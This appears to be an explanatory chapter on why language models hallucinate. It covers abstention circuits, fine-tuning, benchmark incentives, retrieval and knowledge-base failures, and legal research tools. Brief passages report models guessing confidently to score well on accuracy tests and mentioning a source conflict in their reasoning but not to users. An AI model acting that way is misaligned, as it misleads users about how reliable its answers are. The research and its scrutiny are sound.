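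### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's decision to answer or abstain forms across its layers. The study covered ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families (Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4). They tested whether the models answered questions that have an answer and abstained on questions that don't, either because nobody knows the answer or because the accompanying passage leaves out the information needed.

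They measured the decision before the model had written anything. Every possible first token has a score, and some of these tokens open an abstention, such as the start of "Insufficient evidence". The commit-abstain margin is

Δ = highest score of a token that opens an answer − highest score of a token that opens an abstention

If the margin Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, so the best opening for an answer was about 26 times (e³·²⁵) as likely as the best opening for an abstention. Across all the models, the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

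In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time, so the models contained some information about which questions had no answer. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% in the smallest Gemma model.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers put an adjustable gate on every feed-forward layer and every attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. A penalty pushed every gate toward open in one run and toward shut in another. The parts that mattered were those whose gates did not move with the penalty, a median of 5.2% of the total.

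The parts that favour answering tend to come earlier. On average, the margin in favour of answering grew through the first 80% of the layers even when the model eventually abstained correctly, but then it fell sharply. When the model answered an unanswerable question, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the late correction was too weak to reverse it.

Strengthening one group of parts by up to three times changed the models' behaviour as follows:

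| | Answers to unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answer-favouring parts strengthened | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-favouring parts strengthened | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Either change reduces one mistake by about ten points and increases the other by about as much, so making the model more cautious on every question does not solve the problem. The answer-favouring parts also have a stronger effect than the abstention-favouring parts. Multiplying the answer-favouring parts by ten nearly eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but multiplying the abstention-favouring parts by a thousand still left many unsupported answers.

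Removing parts gave less consistent results. Without the abstention-favouring parts, the models switched from abstaining to answering more often than the reverse (17.1% against 7.8%), as expected. But removing the answer-favouring parts also made the models answer more (31.7% against 3.4%). Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts carry much of the distinction between the two kinds of question, and the margin did separate the two kinds much less well without them, with a larger decline than when random parts were removed. If this explanation is right, "answer-favouring" describes only part of what this group does.

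A small classifier that uses the circuit's activity made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the models' own margins. It also cut abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. When it used randomly chosen parts outside the circuit instead, it did about as well as the margins alone. An existing detector called HaMI, which uses the full internal state, averaged about 79%, so the circuit is a convenient source of this information but not the only one. On two question sets that the researchers hadn't used for training, the classifier's average gain fell to 6.9 points.

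Semantic entropy averaged about 0.53 on the same test, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The test is harder than the task Farquhar and colleagues designed it for, because a model can respond to an impossible question with the same refusal every time, and consistent refusals also have low entropy.

Anthropic's account and this one seem to disagree about what models do by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default and answers when familiarity removes the refusal, whereas in the ten open models the tendency to answer builds up first and the tendency to object appears late. The difference could come from the models, the questions or the methods. Nguyen and colleagues also don't cover wrong answers to questions that have a correct answer, such as the one about Kalai's dissertation. The experiments on names are closer to that case but cover fewer models.

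### What fine-tuning teaches

Developers turn a base model into a chat model partly by fine-tuning it on example conversations. The people who write the answers often know facts that the model has not stored. An example meant to show how to answer a question about a minor poet may therefore train the model to respond to unfamiliar names with specific, fluent answers.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such examples in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted facts by how reliably a model could already recall them, then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the others. As it learned them, it made more errors on facts it had known before, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. Stopping training early prevented most of these added errors.

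Kaplan and colleagues' later experiment with realistic names and random identifiers suggests that interference, rather than a learned habit of answering, explains this result. But the experiment measured what happened to old facts, and such a habit would show up mainly on questions the model never had an answer to.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that as test questions became less familiar, the models' outputs drifted towards a default response. The unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data determined that default. When these examples came with specific answers, the model produced a plausible guess of the same type. When the researchers relabelled only these examples "I don't know", the model output "I don't know" instead.

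This fits the circuit evidence well. Pretraining gives the model a rough signal of unfamiliarity, and fine-tuning determines how the model responds to it. The fine-tuning examples labeled "I don't know" therefore have to be unfamiliar to that particular model.

### When a guess pays

Later training and model selection depend on test scores, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, abstaining is never the best choice, because even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

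*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reviewed ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which probably includes "I don't know", gets 3 or 4. A fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so even on this test a fabricated answer can score higher than "I don't know".

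The traditional remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − L(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, one therefore sets the penalty at L = t/(1 − t):

| Answer only if confidence is above | Penalty for a wrong answer |
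|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. The right threshold for answering differs from case to case, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. Without the stated rule, the model cannot adapt to the stakes.

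They tried this on the four models from the two-answer check. When the question didn't mention scoring, the check lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. With an open rubric, the check raised the average score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the models used a version that picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. This shows that the scoring rule can change whether a safeguard looks worthwhile, but not that developers would build different models as a result.

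The models were also overconfident under the open rubrics. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, even though the models had instructions to answer only when they were more than 75% confident. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

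Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. Their scoring also does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess 2001", which could be more useful than a flat claim or a refusal.

### Current error rates

The company Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions from fields such as law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

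wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Right answers don't appear in the formula, so the rate is not the share of all replies that are false. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it has failed to give a right one. To get the share of all questions answered wrongly, one multiplies it by the share not answered correctly:

wrong answers overall = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

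According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%. About 4.6% of its replies were therefore wrong (0.11 × the 42% it did not answer correctly). The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and some of the figures below are calculated from it. The models ran at high or maximum reasoning effort.

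| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22% | 46 |

Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same net score but behave very differently. Fable answers 20 more questions in every hundred correctly, and also gets 20 more wrong. The net score treats these as equal because it uses a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3, Argon would score about 42 and Fable 2. With no penalty, Fable would win by 68 to 48. (These comparisons assume that neither model changes its behaviour when the penalty changes.)

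The hallucination rate can rise without the model making more errors. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 10 errors out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still makes 10 errors, but the rate rises to 10/30, or 33%. Between Argon and Carbon, most of the increase comes from additional errors, since the share of all questions answered wrongly roughly doubled.

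*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), a later news report, gives Carbon a rate of 4.2% instead of 11%. It dates the figure to an update of 7 November 2026 and calls it the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. The report may have confused Carbon with Argon, which fits that description with a rate of 4% and an accuracy of 48%. It also describes Carbon as unreleased, although Carbon had been public since 10 November (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). A new test run could also explain the difference, but the 11% comes directly from the company that runs the test and agrees with its other published scores.

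Restraint has improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Carbon's 54 comes from a version without many of the easier questions. By mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

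The incentives have also shifted a little. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives 10% of the weight in its main ranking of models to accuracy on this test and 5% to not hallucinating.

### The same model with and without permission to guess

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports results that distinguish what a model has stored from its decision to answer. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, took SimpleQA twice, once as usual and once with a statement that abstaining would earn nothing and that they should make their best guess.

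| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, usual question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, usual question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the usual questions, o4-mini looks slightly more knowledgeable than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models guess, their results are almost the same, with GPT-5-mini slightly ahead. Most of the difference came from when each model answered.

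GPT-5-mini was also fairly good at declining questions it would have got wrong. By default, about 43% of its answers were right. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred, but only around 9% of those extra answers were right.

The instruction changed none of the model's parameters, so the false answers in the second run, whether neighbour substitutions, splices or prior guesses, were already available in the first. In the first run, the model wrote "I don't know" in place of most of them. Blending can supply the content of a false answer, but a separate step determines whether the model gives it, and developers can train that step without repairing the model's memory. Argon's low hallucination rate is therefore not evidence that its stored facts interfere with each other less.

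## How retrieval fails

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for text related to a question and adds what it finds to the prompt. The model can then read the answer instead of recalling it. This prevents errors only if the search finds the right text, the text is true and the model uses it.

Suppose that a potter named Charles Darwin was born in Whitby, and that the only page about him is on a small museum's website. He is invented, but the naturalist Charles Darwin was born in Shrewsbury and had a famous potter, Josiah Wedgwood, as a grandfather. A user asks, "In which town was the potter Charles Darwin born?" A typical system handles this question in six steps, and each can fail:

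1. **Splitting.** Before any question arrives, a program cuts the documents into short passages. It may separate the potter's name from his birthplace.
2. **Embedding.** An encoder turns each passage, and later the question, into a vector. The vectors may not keep the two Darwins apart.
3. **Nearest-neighbour search.** The program finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. These may be about the naturalist.
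4. **Reranking.** A slower model reads each of these passages together with the question and reorders them. It may prefer a clear statement of the wrong man's birthplace.
5. **Reading.** The language model answers from the top passages. It may answer even if they don't contain the birthplace, or ignore them if they do.
6. **Citing.** The system links the answer to a source. The source may be real but not support the answer.

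Retrieval leaves some errors in place and introduces others. A model that would have answered "Shrewsbury" from memory may still do so because the search missed the museum's page, in which case retrieval has failed to correct an existing error. If the model would have declined to answer, but now gives Shrewsbury because the search returned the naturalist's biography, retrieval has introduced the error. False or outdated documents and misleading citations can also introduce errors.

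### A search among neighbours

A simplified embedding might have only four entries, which measure how much a text is about the name Charles Darwin, birth, pottery and science. Real embeddings have many more entries, and their meanings are less clear.

| Text | Vector | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| The question | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Museum page, first passage: "Charles Darwin made salt-glazed jugs." | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 0.91 |
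| Biography of the naturalist: "Charles Darwin was born in Shrewsbury." | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 0.83 |
| Museum page, second passage: "He was born in Whitby, above his father's pottery." | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.58 |

The passage with the answer ranks last because it contains "he" instead of the name. If the name were added, the passage's vector would match the question's exactly and it would rank first. Without it, a system that keeps five passages might select the museum's first passage and four from the many biographies of the naturalist. The model could then splice details from these accurate documents and write that Charles Darwin, a potter known for salt-glazed jugs, was born in Shrewsbury.

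Embedding search returns whatever is closest to the query, even if the right item is missing, unless someone sets a minimum similarity. The interpolation explanation attributes the same weakness to the model's memory. *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (2026) points out that general embeddings measure broad similarity and aren't designed to recognise whether two texts refer to the same person or thing.

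An early demonstration came from Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. They built EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about 24 relations, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" They compared DPR, which searches by embedding, with BM25, an older method that matches words. The scores show how often the top 20 passages included one with the answer:

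| | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (real search queries) | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| Where was this person born? | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| Who is this person married to? | 35.6% | 89.7% |

DPR's training data included Natural Questions, which explains part of its lead over BM25 there. On EntityQuestions, DPR did well with the most common names, but its accuracy dropped quickly for rarer ones, much as language models do worse on rare facts. BM25's accuracy depended less on how common a name was.

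Further training suggests that the problem lay mostly in DPR's passage encoder, which is separate from its question encoder. Training only the question encoder on birthplace questions raised accuracy on them from 25.4% to 45.4%, while training only the passage encoder raised it to 72.8%. The names in the training questions shared no words with those in the test. Passages about different people's birthplaces formed a tight cluster in a plot of the original embeddings and spread out after training. The plot used t-SNE, which can distort distances, but the training results also suggest that the passages had been crowded too closely in the search index to tell apart. Training both encoders on birthplaces relieved this crowding but lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

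### When two people share a name

Matching words helps with a rare name like Arve Furset, but not when two people have the same name. For *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021), Chen, Gudipati and colleagues collected thousands of shared names and wrote questions that each fit only one person with the name. When they asked which instrument Abe Lincoln plays, a retriever called BLINK ranked the president first and his assassin, John Wilkes Booth, second. The page about Abe Lincoln the trombonist came sixth.

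For questions about people, these are the shares for which each method ranked the right page first:

| Method | Best-known person with the name | Lesser-known people |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (matches words) | 28.2% | 7.3% |
| DPR (compares embeddings) | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| BLINK (identifies the entity named) | 40.5% | 24.6% |
| Bootleg (identifies the entity named) | 77.1% | 59.1% |

Bootleg did best because it is designed to identify which person a question refers to, but it found the right page for every question about a name for only 36.1% of names. Tests on famous people can be misleading because a system that always returns the president's page will answer every question about the president correctly, even though it can't distinguish him from the trombonist.

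Encoders have improved since 2021, but newer work still reports similar mistakes. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) found that text encoders can fail to recognise entities or events even in simple cases. In *SemanticALLI* (2026), the requests "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel" had a cosine similarity of about 0.96, although they require incompatible ways of crediting revenue. Embedding search alone would have treated them as the same request, but a second check that compared words caught the difference.

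The web search study *Octen-WebGR* (2026) examined queries from people looking for a particular site. In one test, embedding search ranked the site they wanted second to tenth for 30.8% of the traffic. For "threads", it ranked thread.com above threads.com, and for "wa web" it ranked the government of Western Australia above WhatsApp. Not all of these cases are failures, since some users may also have been happy with the first result.

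Systems can avoid such confusion. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) tested 50 names that combined a form of "John" with different surnames. Changing how the text was written before embedding it and comparing the embeddings by cosine similarity separated different names from exact matches much more clearly. Combining methods also helps. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) notes that embeddings can connect "OKC" with Oklahoma City, which share no sequence of letters, while comparing short sequences of letters connects the misspelling "Montegomery" with Montgomery. Neither method can separate two people called Charles Darwin by name alone, so the system has to use a distinguishing description, in this case the word "potter".

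These studies show that embedding search and language models both do poorly on rare and similar entities, but not that they confuse the same pairs. One could test this by asking a model about many pairs of similar people without giving it documents, running the same questions through a search engine and comparing the errors. If the errors overlap, search would be least reliable on the questions the model most often gets wrong on its own.

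### Why better search produces more misleading mistakes

A passage about volcanoes is unlikely to make a model give the wrong birthplace for a potter. A passage about another Charles Darwin might. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this risk by giving a model a question and a passage without the answer. They told the model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't answer the question. The distracting effect of a passage p for a question q is

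DE(q, p) = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE" given q and p

If the model has a 30% chance of declining to answer, the passage's distracting effect is 0.7. A model might also answer from memory, which would raise the score even if the passage had no influence. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question.

They searched Wikipedia for answers to questions from four public datasets and removed every passage that contained or implied the right answer. Among the remaining passages, those the search ranked higher were more distracting. Reranking made the top five even more distracting. This makes sense, because a wrong passage that reaches the top has scored well on relevance twice, first in the search and then in the reranking. In the Darwin example, a reranker could easily put "Charles Darwin was born in Shrewsbury" above the museum's first passage,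 which doesn't mention a birthplace.

Amiraz and colleagues also confirmed an earlier finding that irrelevant passages from strong retrievers mislead models more than those from weak ones. Distracting passages reduced accuracy even when the prompt also contained the right passage. A strong retriever can still be the better choice, since it finds the right passage more often. They tested open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, so newer frontier models may be less affected. Fine-tuning a model on deliberately distracting passages raised its accuracy by up to 7.5% compared with fine-tuning on ordinary retrieval data.

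### Text that is relevant but insufficient

The museum's first passage is about the right man, but it doesn't say where he was born. In *Sufficient Context* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Joren, Zhang and colleagues distinguish relevance from sufficiency. Retrieved text is sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. For example, someone might ask which laboratory had a room 404 that supposedly gave the 404 error its name. A passage explaining that the error means a web server can't find a page is relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't mention the laboratory, CERN.

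The definition also covers ambiguous text. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to determine Ali's country, since there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

A system can check whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer a question before it answers, because the check requires only the question and the text, not the right answer. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

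However, sufficient text can be false or about the wrong person. If the user asks only "Where was Charles Darwin born?" and means the potter, the naturalist's biography is sufficient under this definition. The check can detect that a birthplace is missing, but it can't correct a search that found a complete answer about someone else with the same name.

Of the 115 labelled examples, 63 had sufficient text and 52 did not. The models responded as follows:

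| Response | Text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Sufficient | 3.2% | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| Wrong | Insufficient | 36.5% | 40.4% | 15.4% |
| Declined | Sufficient | 11.1% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Declined | Insufficient | 53.8% | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| Right | Sufficient | 85.7% | 84.1% | 82.5% |
| Right | Insufficient | 9.6% | 9.6% | 23.1% |

Each example accounts for almost two percentage points, so small differences mean little. But Gemini and Claude gave far more wrong answers when the text was insufficient. Both also made some errors when the text was sufficient, and better search would not prevent those.

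Adding documents also made models decline to answer less often. On a larger set of questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% without documents and 52% with them. The share fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this change is an improvement, because a model should answer when it has the information, but models also answer when they don't have it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that the open model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only questions for which the documents were insufficient, and these may be harder than the rest, so retrieval might not account for the whole increase.

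Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident. This would fit what is known about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has a circuit that makes it decline to answer by default until a familiar name suppresses the circuit. A prompt full of text about Charles Darwin might have a similar effect. But Joren and colleagues measured only the models' answers, not their internal states.

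A system that declined to answer whenever the retrieved text was insufficient would lose many correct answers. On three public datasets, the strongest models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient text, because they had memorized the answer, filled in a missing step or guessed between a few options. Joren and colleagues decided when to answer by combining the label for whether the text was sufficient with the model's confidence. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%, though it didn't help Gemma on one of the datasets.

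The system can also search again. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a user who asks for the specifications of the server used in a project. The project's documents contain only the server's ID, so the system needs a second search with that ID. Repeating the search until the text is sufficient can fix this kind of gap, but not if the missing fact isn't in the collection.

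### When a document contradicts memory

Even when the search finds a complete answer, the model may have learned a different one in training. Retrieval corrects an error if the document is right and the model uses it, but introduces one if the model replaces a correct answer with a false one from the document.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested both cases with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They asked each question first without a document, then with one that contained either the right answer or an altered one, such as a dose multiplied by a number between 0.1 and 10.

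| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |

These models held on to a wrong answer in only 4–7% of cases where the document was right, and the remaining answers matched neither source. They more often made the opposite mistake of following a false document.

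A model was more likely to follow a document if it had given its own answer a low probability, or if the document's answer was close to its own. GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of a drug whose real maximum is 30 mg. It switched to 45 mg when a document contained that figure, but kept its answer when the figure was 300 mg. Likewise, it accepted Sevastopol as the birthplace of a man born in Simferopol, but rejected "Simpsonsopolis". A document about a similar person would usually contain a realistic answer, so a model will probably accept the wrong answer if such a document is retrieved by mistake.

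Wu and colleagues also added four more documents chosen by embedding similarity. GPT-4o and Claude Opus then followed the false document less often, but their overall accuracy fell and more of their answers matched neither that document nor their memory.

Newer models still tend to follow documents. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one false sentence, such as the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. He then varied the conversation and the instructions:

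| Share of answers that followed the false sentence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 99.1% | 98.4% | 97.6% | about 85% |
| After the model had given its own answer | 85.1% | 84.0% | 96.0% | 72.5% |
| Told to use its own knowledge (100 questions) | 7.6% | 6.1% | 11.8% | 50.6% |

Not all of these answers replaced correct ones, since Claude was right on only 52% of the questions without a document, and GPT-5.5 on 62%. But when Jeripity Venkata looked only at questions GPT-5.5 had answered correctly, the model followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time, even though the prompt reminded it of its earlier answer. The last row of the table shows that the first three models can usually resist a false sentence if told to. Without that instruction, they may treat a statement in the prompt as something the user wants them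 to accept. Each document was a single sentence, so the rates may differ for real search results.

Models were less likely to follow a false sentence when they had already given their own answer and the fact was well known. When Claude had answered first, it followed the false sentence for 95.3% of the least popular subjects and 71.7% of the most popular. People need retrieval most for obscure facts, which are also the facts for which a model is most likely to follow a false document.

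*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models resist documents most consistently when a fact can change over time or is open to dispute, so popularity isn't always the best predictor of resistance. Jeripity Venkata found that how often people edited a subject's database entry made no difference, but his questions were mostly about stable facts such as films and their directors. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) cites studies in which large models relied too much on their memory and rejected documents that contradicted it.

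### Whether the user learns of the conflict

A model that follows a false document could still warn the user that the document conflicts with what it learned in training. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, do this. The test used questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, so the conflicts involved facts the models could recall. Another model wrote realistic documents supporting a wrong answer.

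On multiple-choice questions, the models chose the false answer most of the time, though GPT and Claude did so less often than the others. They did best on an older test with openly absurd claims. Only about a third of all responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini and the two open models mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user, so some users would not see a conflict that the model had already noted.

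In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a false document, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible. Users are also least likely to notice the plausible errors. Luo and colleagues had models rate plausibility, so experts might sort the claims differently. GPT-5.4 usually completed the task, and it corrected the false claim more often than the other models did. Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse.

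### A field test of legal research tools

Commercial legal research tools combine all these steps, and some companies have advertised them as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three such tools with 202 questions covering general legal research, law that varies by place or time, simple facts about cases, and false assumptions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad.

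The researchers checked every response by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused, gave an irrelevant answer or left out citations for its main claims. Another reviewer independently graded 48 responses and agreed with the original grades 85.4% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
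|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 18% |

Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate mainly because it gave so few complete answers. Almost half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with about 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which left more room for errors. The questions were deliberately difficult, so these aren't the rates a lawyer would see in everyday use.

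The tools list the documents they retrieve, which allowed Magesh and colleagues to look for likely causes. One hallucination could have several:

| Share of hallucinations with this cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misused the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |

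Some search errors look like confusion between neighbours in embedding space. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the judge's name had an embedding close to those of the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name, William Luther, though they couldn't inspect the search system to confirm this.

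Other errors came from misreading the sources. Westlaw cited the right Supreme Court case on how to count the money returned after a fraudulent loan, but stated the opposite of what the court decided. In another answer, it took a company's promise to its users, which a court had only described, and attributed it to the court.

Outdated law caused errors that are harder to spot. When the researchers asked about the legal standard for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave one that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It linked to a real case that no court had overruled, but that case described the old standard. To catch the error, a lawyer would have had to read the case and know that the standard had since changed, because checking that the citation existed would have revealed nothing wrong.

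The study can't show exactly which errors retrieval introduced, because nobody outside the companies could run the same tools without their search systems. GPT-4 without search hallucinated more often than any of the tools, but it may differ from the models inside them. When the search missed a relevant source, the model might have given a wrong answer even without retrieval. An error is more likely to have come from retrieval when the answer repeats an overruled case from the search results.

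The tests took place between March and May 2024, so the results don't cover the second version of LexisNexis's tool, released soon afterwards, or later products. In the tests, Westlaw sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that a safeguard removed citations to cases marked as no longer valid but kept the sentences based on them, leaving users without a link to check the claims most likely to be wrong.

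## How grounding in a knowledge base fails

Embedding search can confuse two people called Charles Darwin because it ranks passages by their closeness to the query. A knowledge base stores each fact as a separate record that a program can look up exactly. But people ask questions in ordinary words, and turning those words into a lookup reintroduces some of the same confusion.

### Facts as exact records

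Wikidata is a free knowledge base edited by volunteers. According to *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), it describes more than 100 million concepts. It stores facts as triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object. Each subject has an identifier that starts with Q, and each relation has one that starts with P. In *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), the example is the painter Diego Velázquez, who is Q297, and the relation "date of birth", which is P569. To find the date, a program can run this query, written in the language SPARQL:

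`SELECT ?date WHERE { wd:Q297 wdt:P569 ?date }`

The database finds the record with this subject and relation and returns its object. Records can also have qualifiers, such as a fact's start and end dates, and references, which name a source.

This lookup can't blend two records because it requires an exact identifier match. Records about other painters, however similar, add nothing to the answer, unlike facts in a matrix memory. If no record matches, the result is empty. Training a model on a knowledge graph, as Hron and colleagues did, loses this advantage because it moves the facts into shared parameters.

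### From a question to a false answer

Suppose a small knowledge base contains both the naturalist and the invented potter from Whitby:

| Subject | Relation | Object | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: Charles Darwin, naturalist | place of birth | Shrewsbury | a biography |
| D2: Charles Darwin, potter | place of birth | Whitby | the museum's website |
| D2: Charles Darwin, potter | place of work | York | the museum's website |

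A system takes six steps to answer "In which town was the potter Charles Darwin born?"

1. **Recognising the entity.** It finds the words that name something, in this case "Charles Darwin".
2. **Linking.** It chooses an identifier for that name, which should be D2.
3. **Choosing the relation.** It matches "born" and "town" to "place of birth".
4. **Writing the query.** It combines D2 and "place of birth" into a query.
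5. **Running the query.** The database returns Whitby.
6. **Putting the result into words.** A model writes a sentence and adds the source.

If the first step keeps the name but drops the word "potter", two entities match, and the linker picks D1 because the naturalist is much better known. Every later step then works correctly. The query for D1's place of birth returns Shrewsbury. The model that writes the answer still has the question in its input, so it writes "The potter Charles Darwin was born in Shrewsbury" and cites the biography. The record is true and the biography supports it, but the sentence attributes the naturalist's birthplace to the potter the user asked about.

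The system can also give a wrong answer by choosing a similar relation. If the user asks where the potter came from, it might choose "place of work" and answer York. If the potter had no entry, D1 would be the only Charles Darwin available, so the linker would have to reject an exact name match to avoid choosing the wrong person.

In each case the lookup returns one whole record, so the error most resembles neighbour substitution. A language model that links entities may confuse them for the same reasons it does when answering from memory. A linker that always picks the most famous match is closer to making a prior guess.

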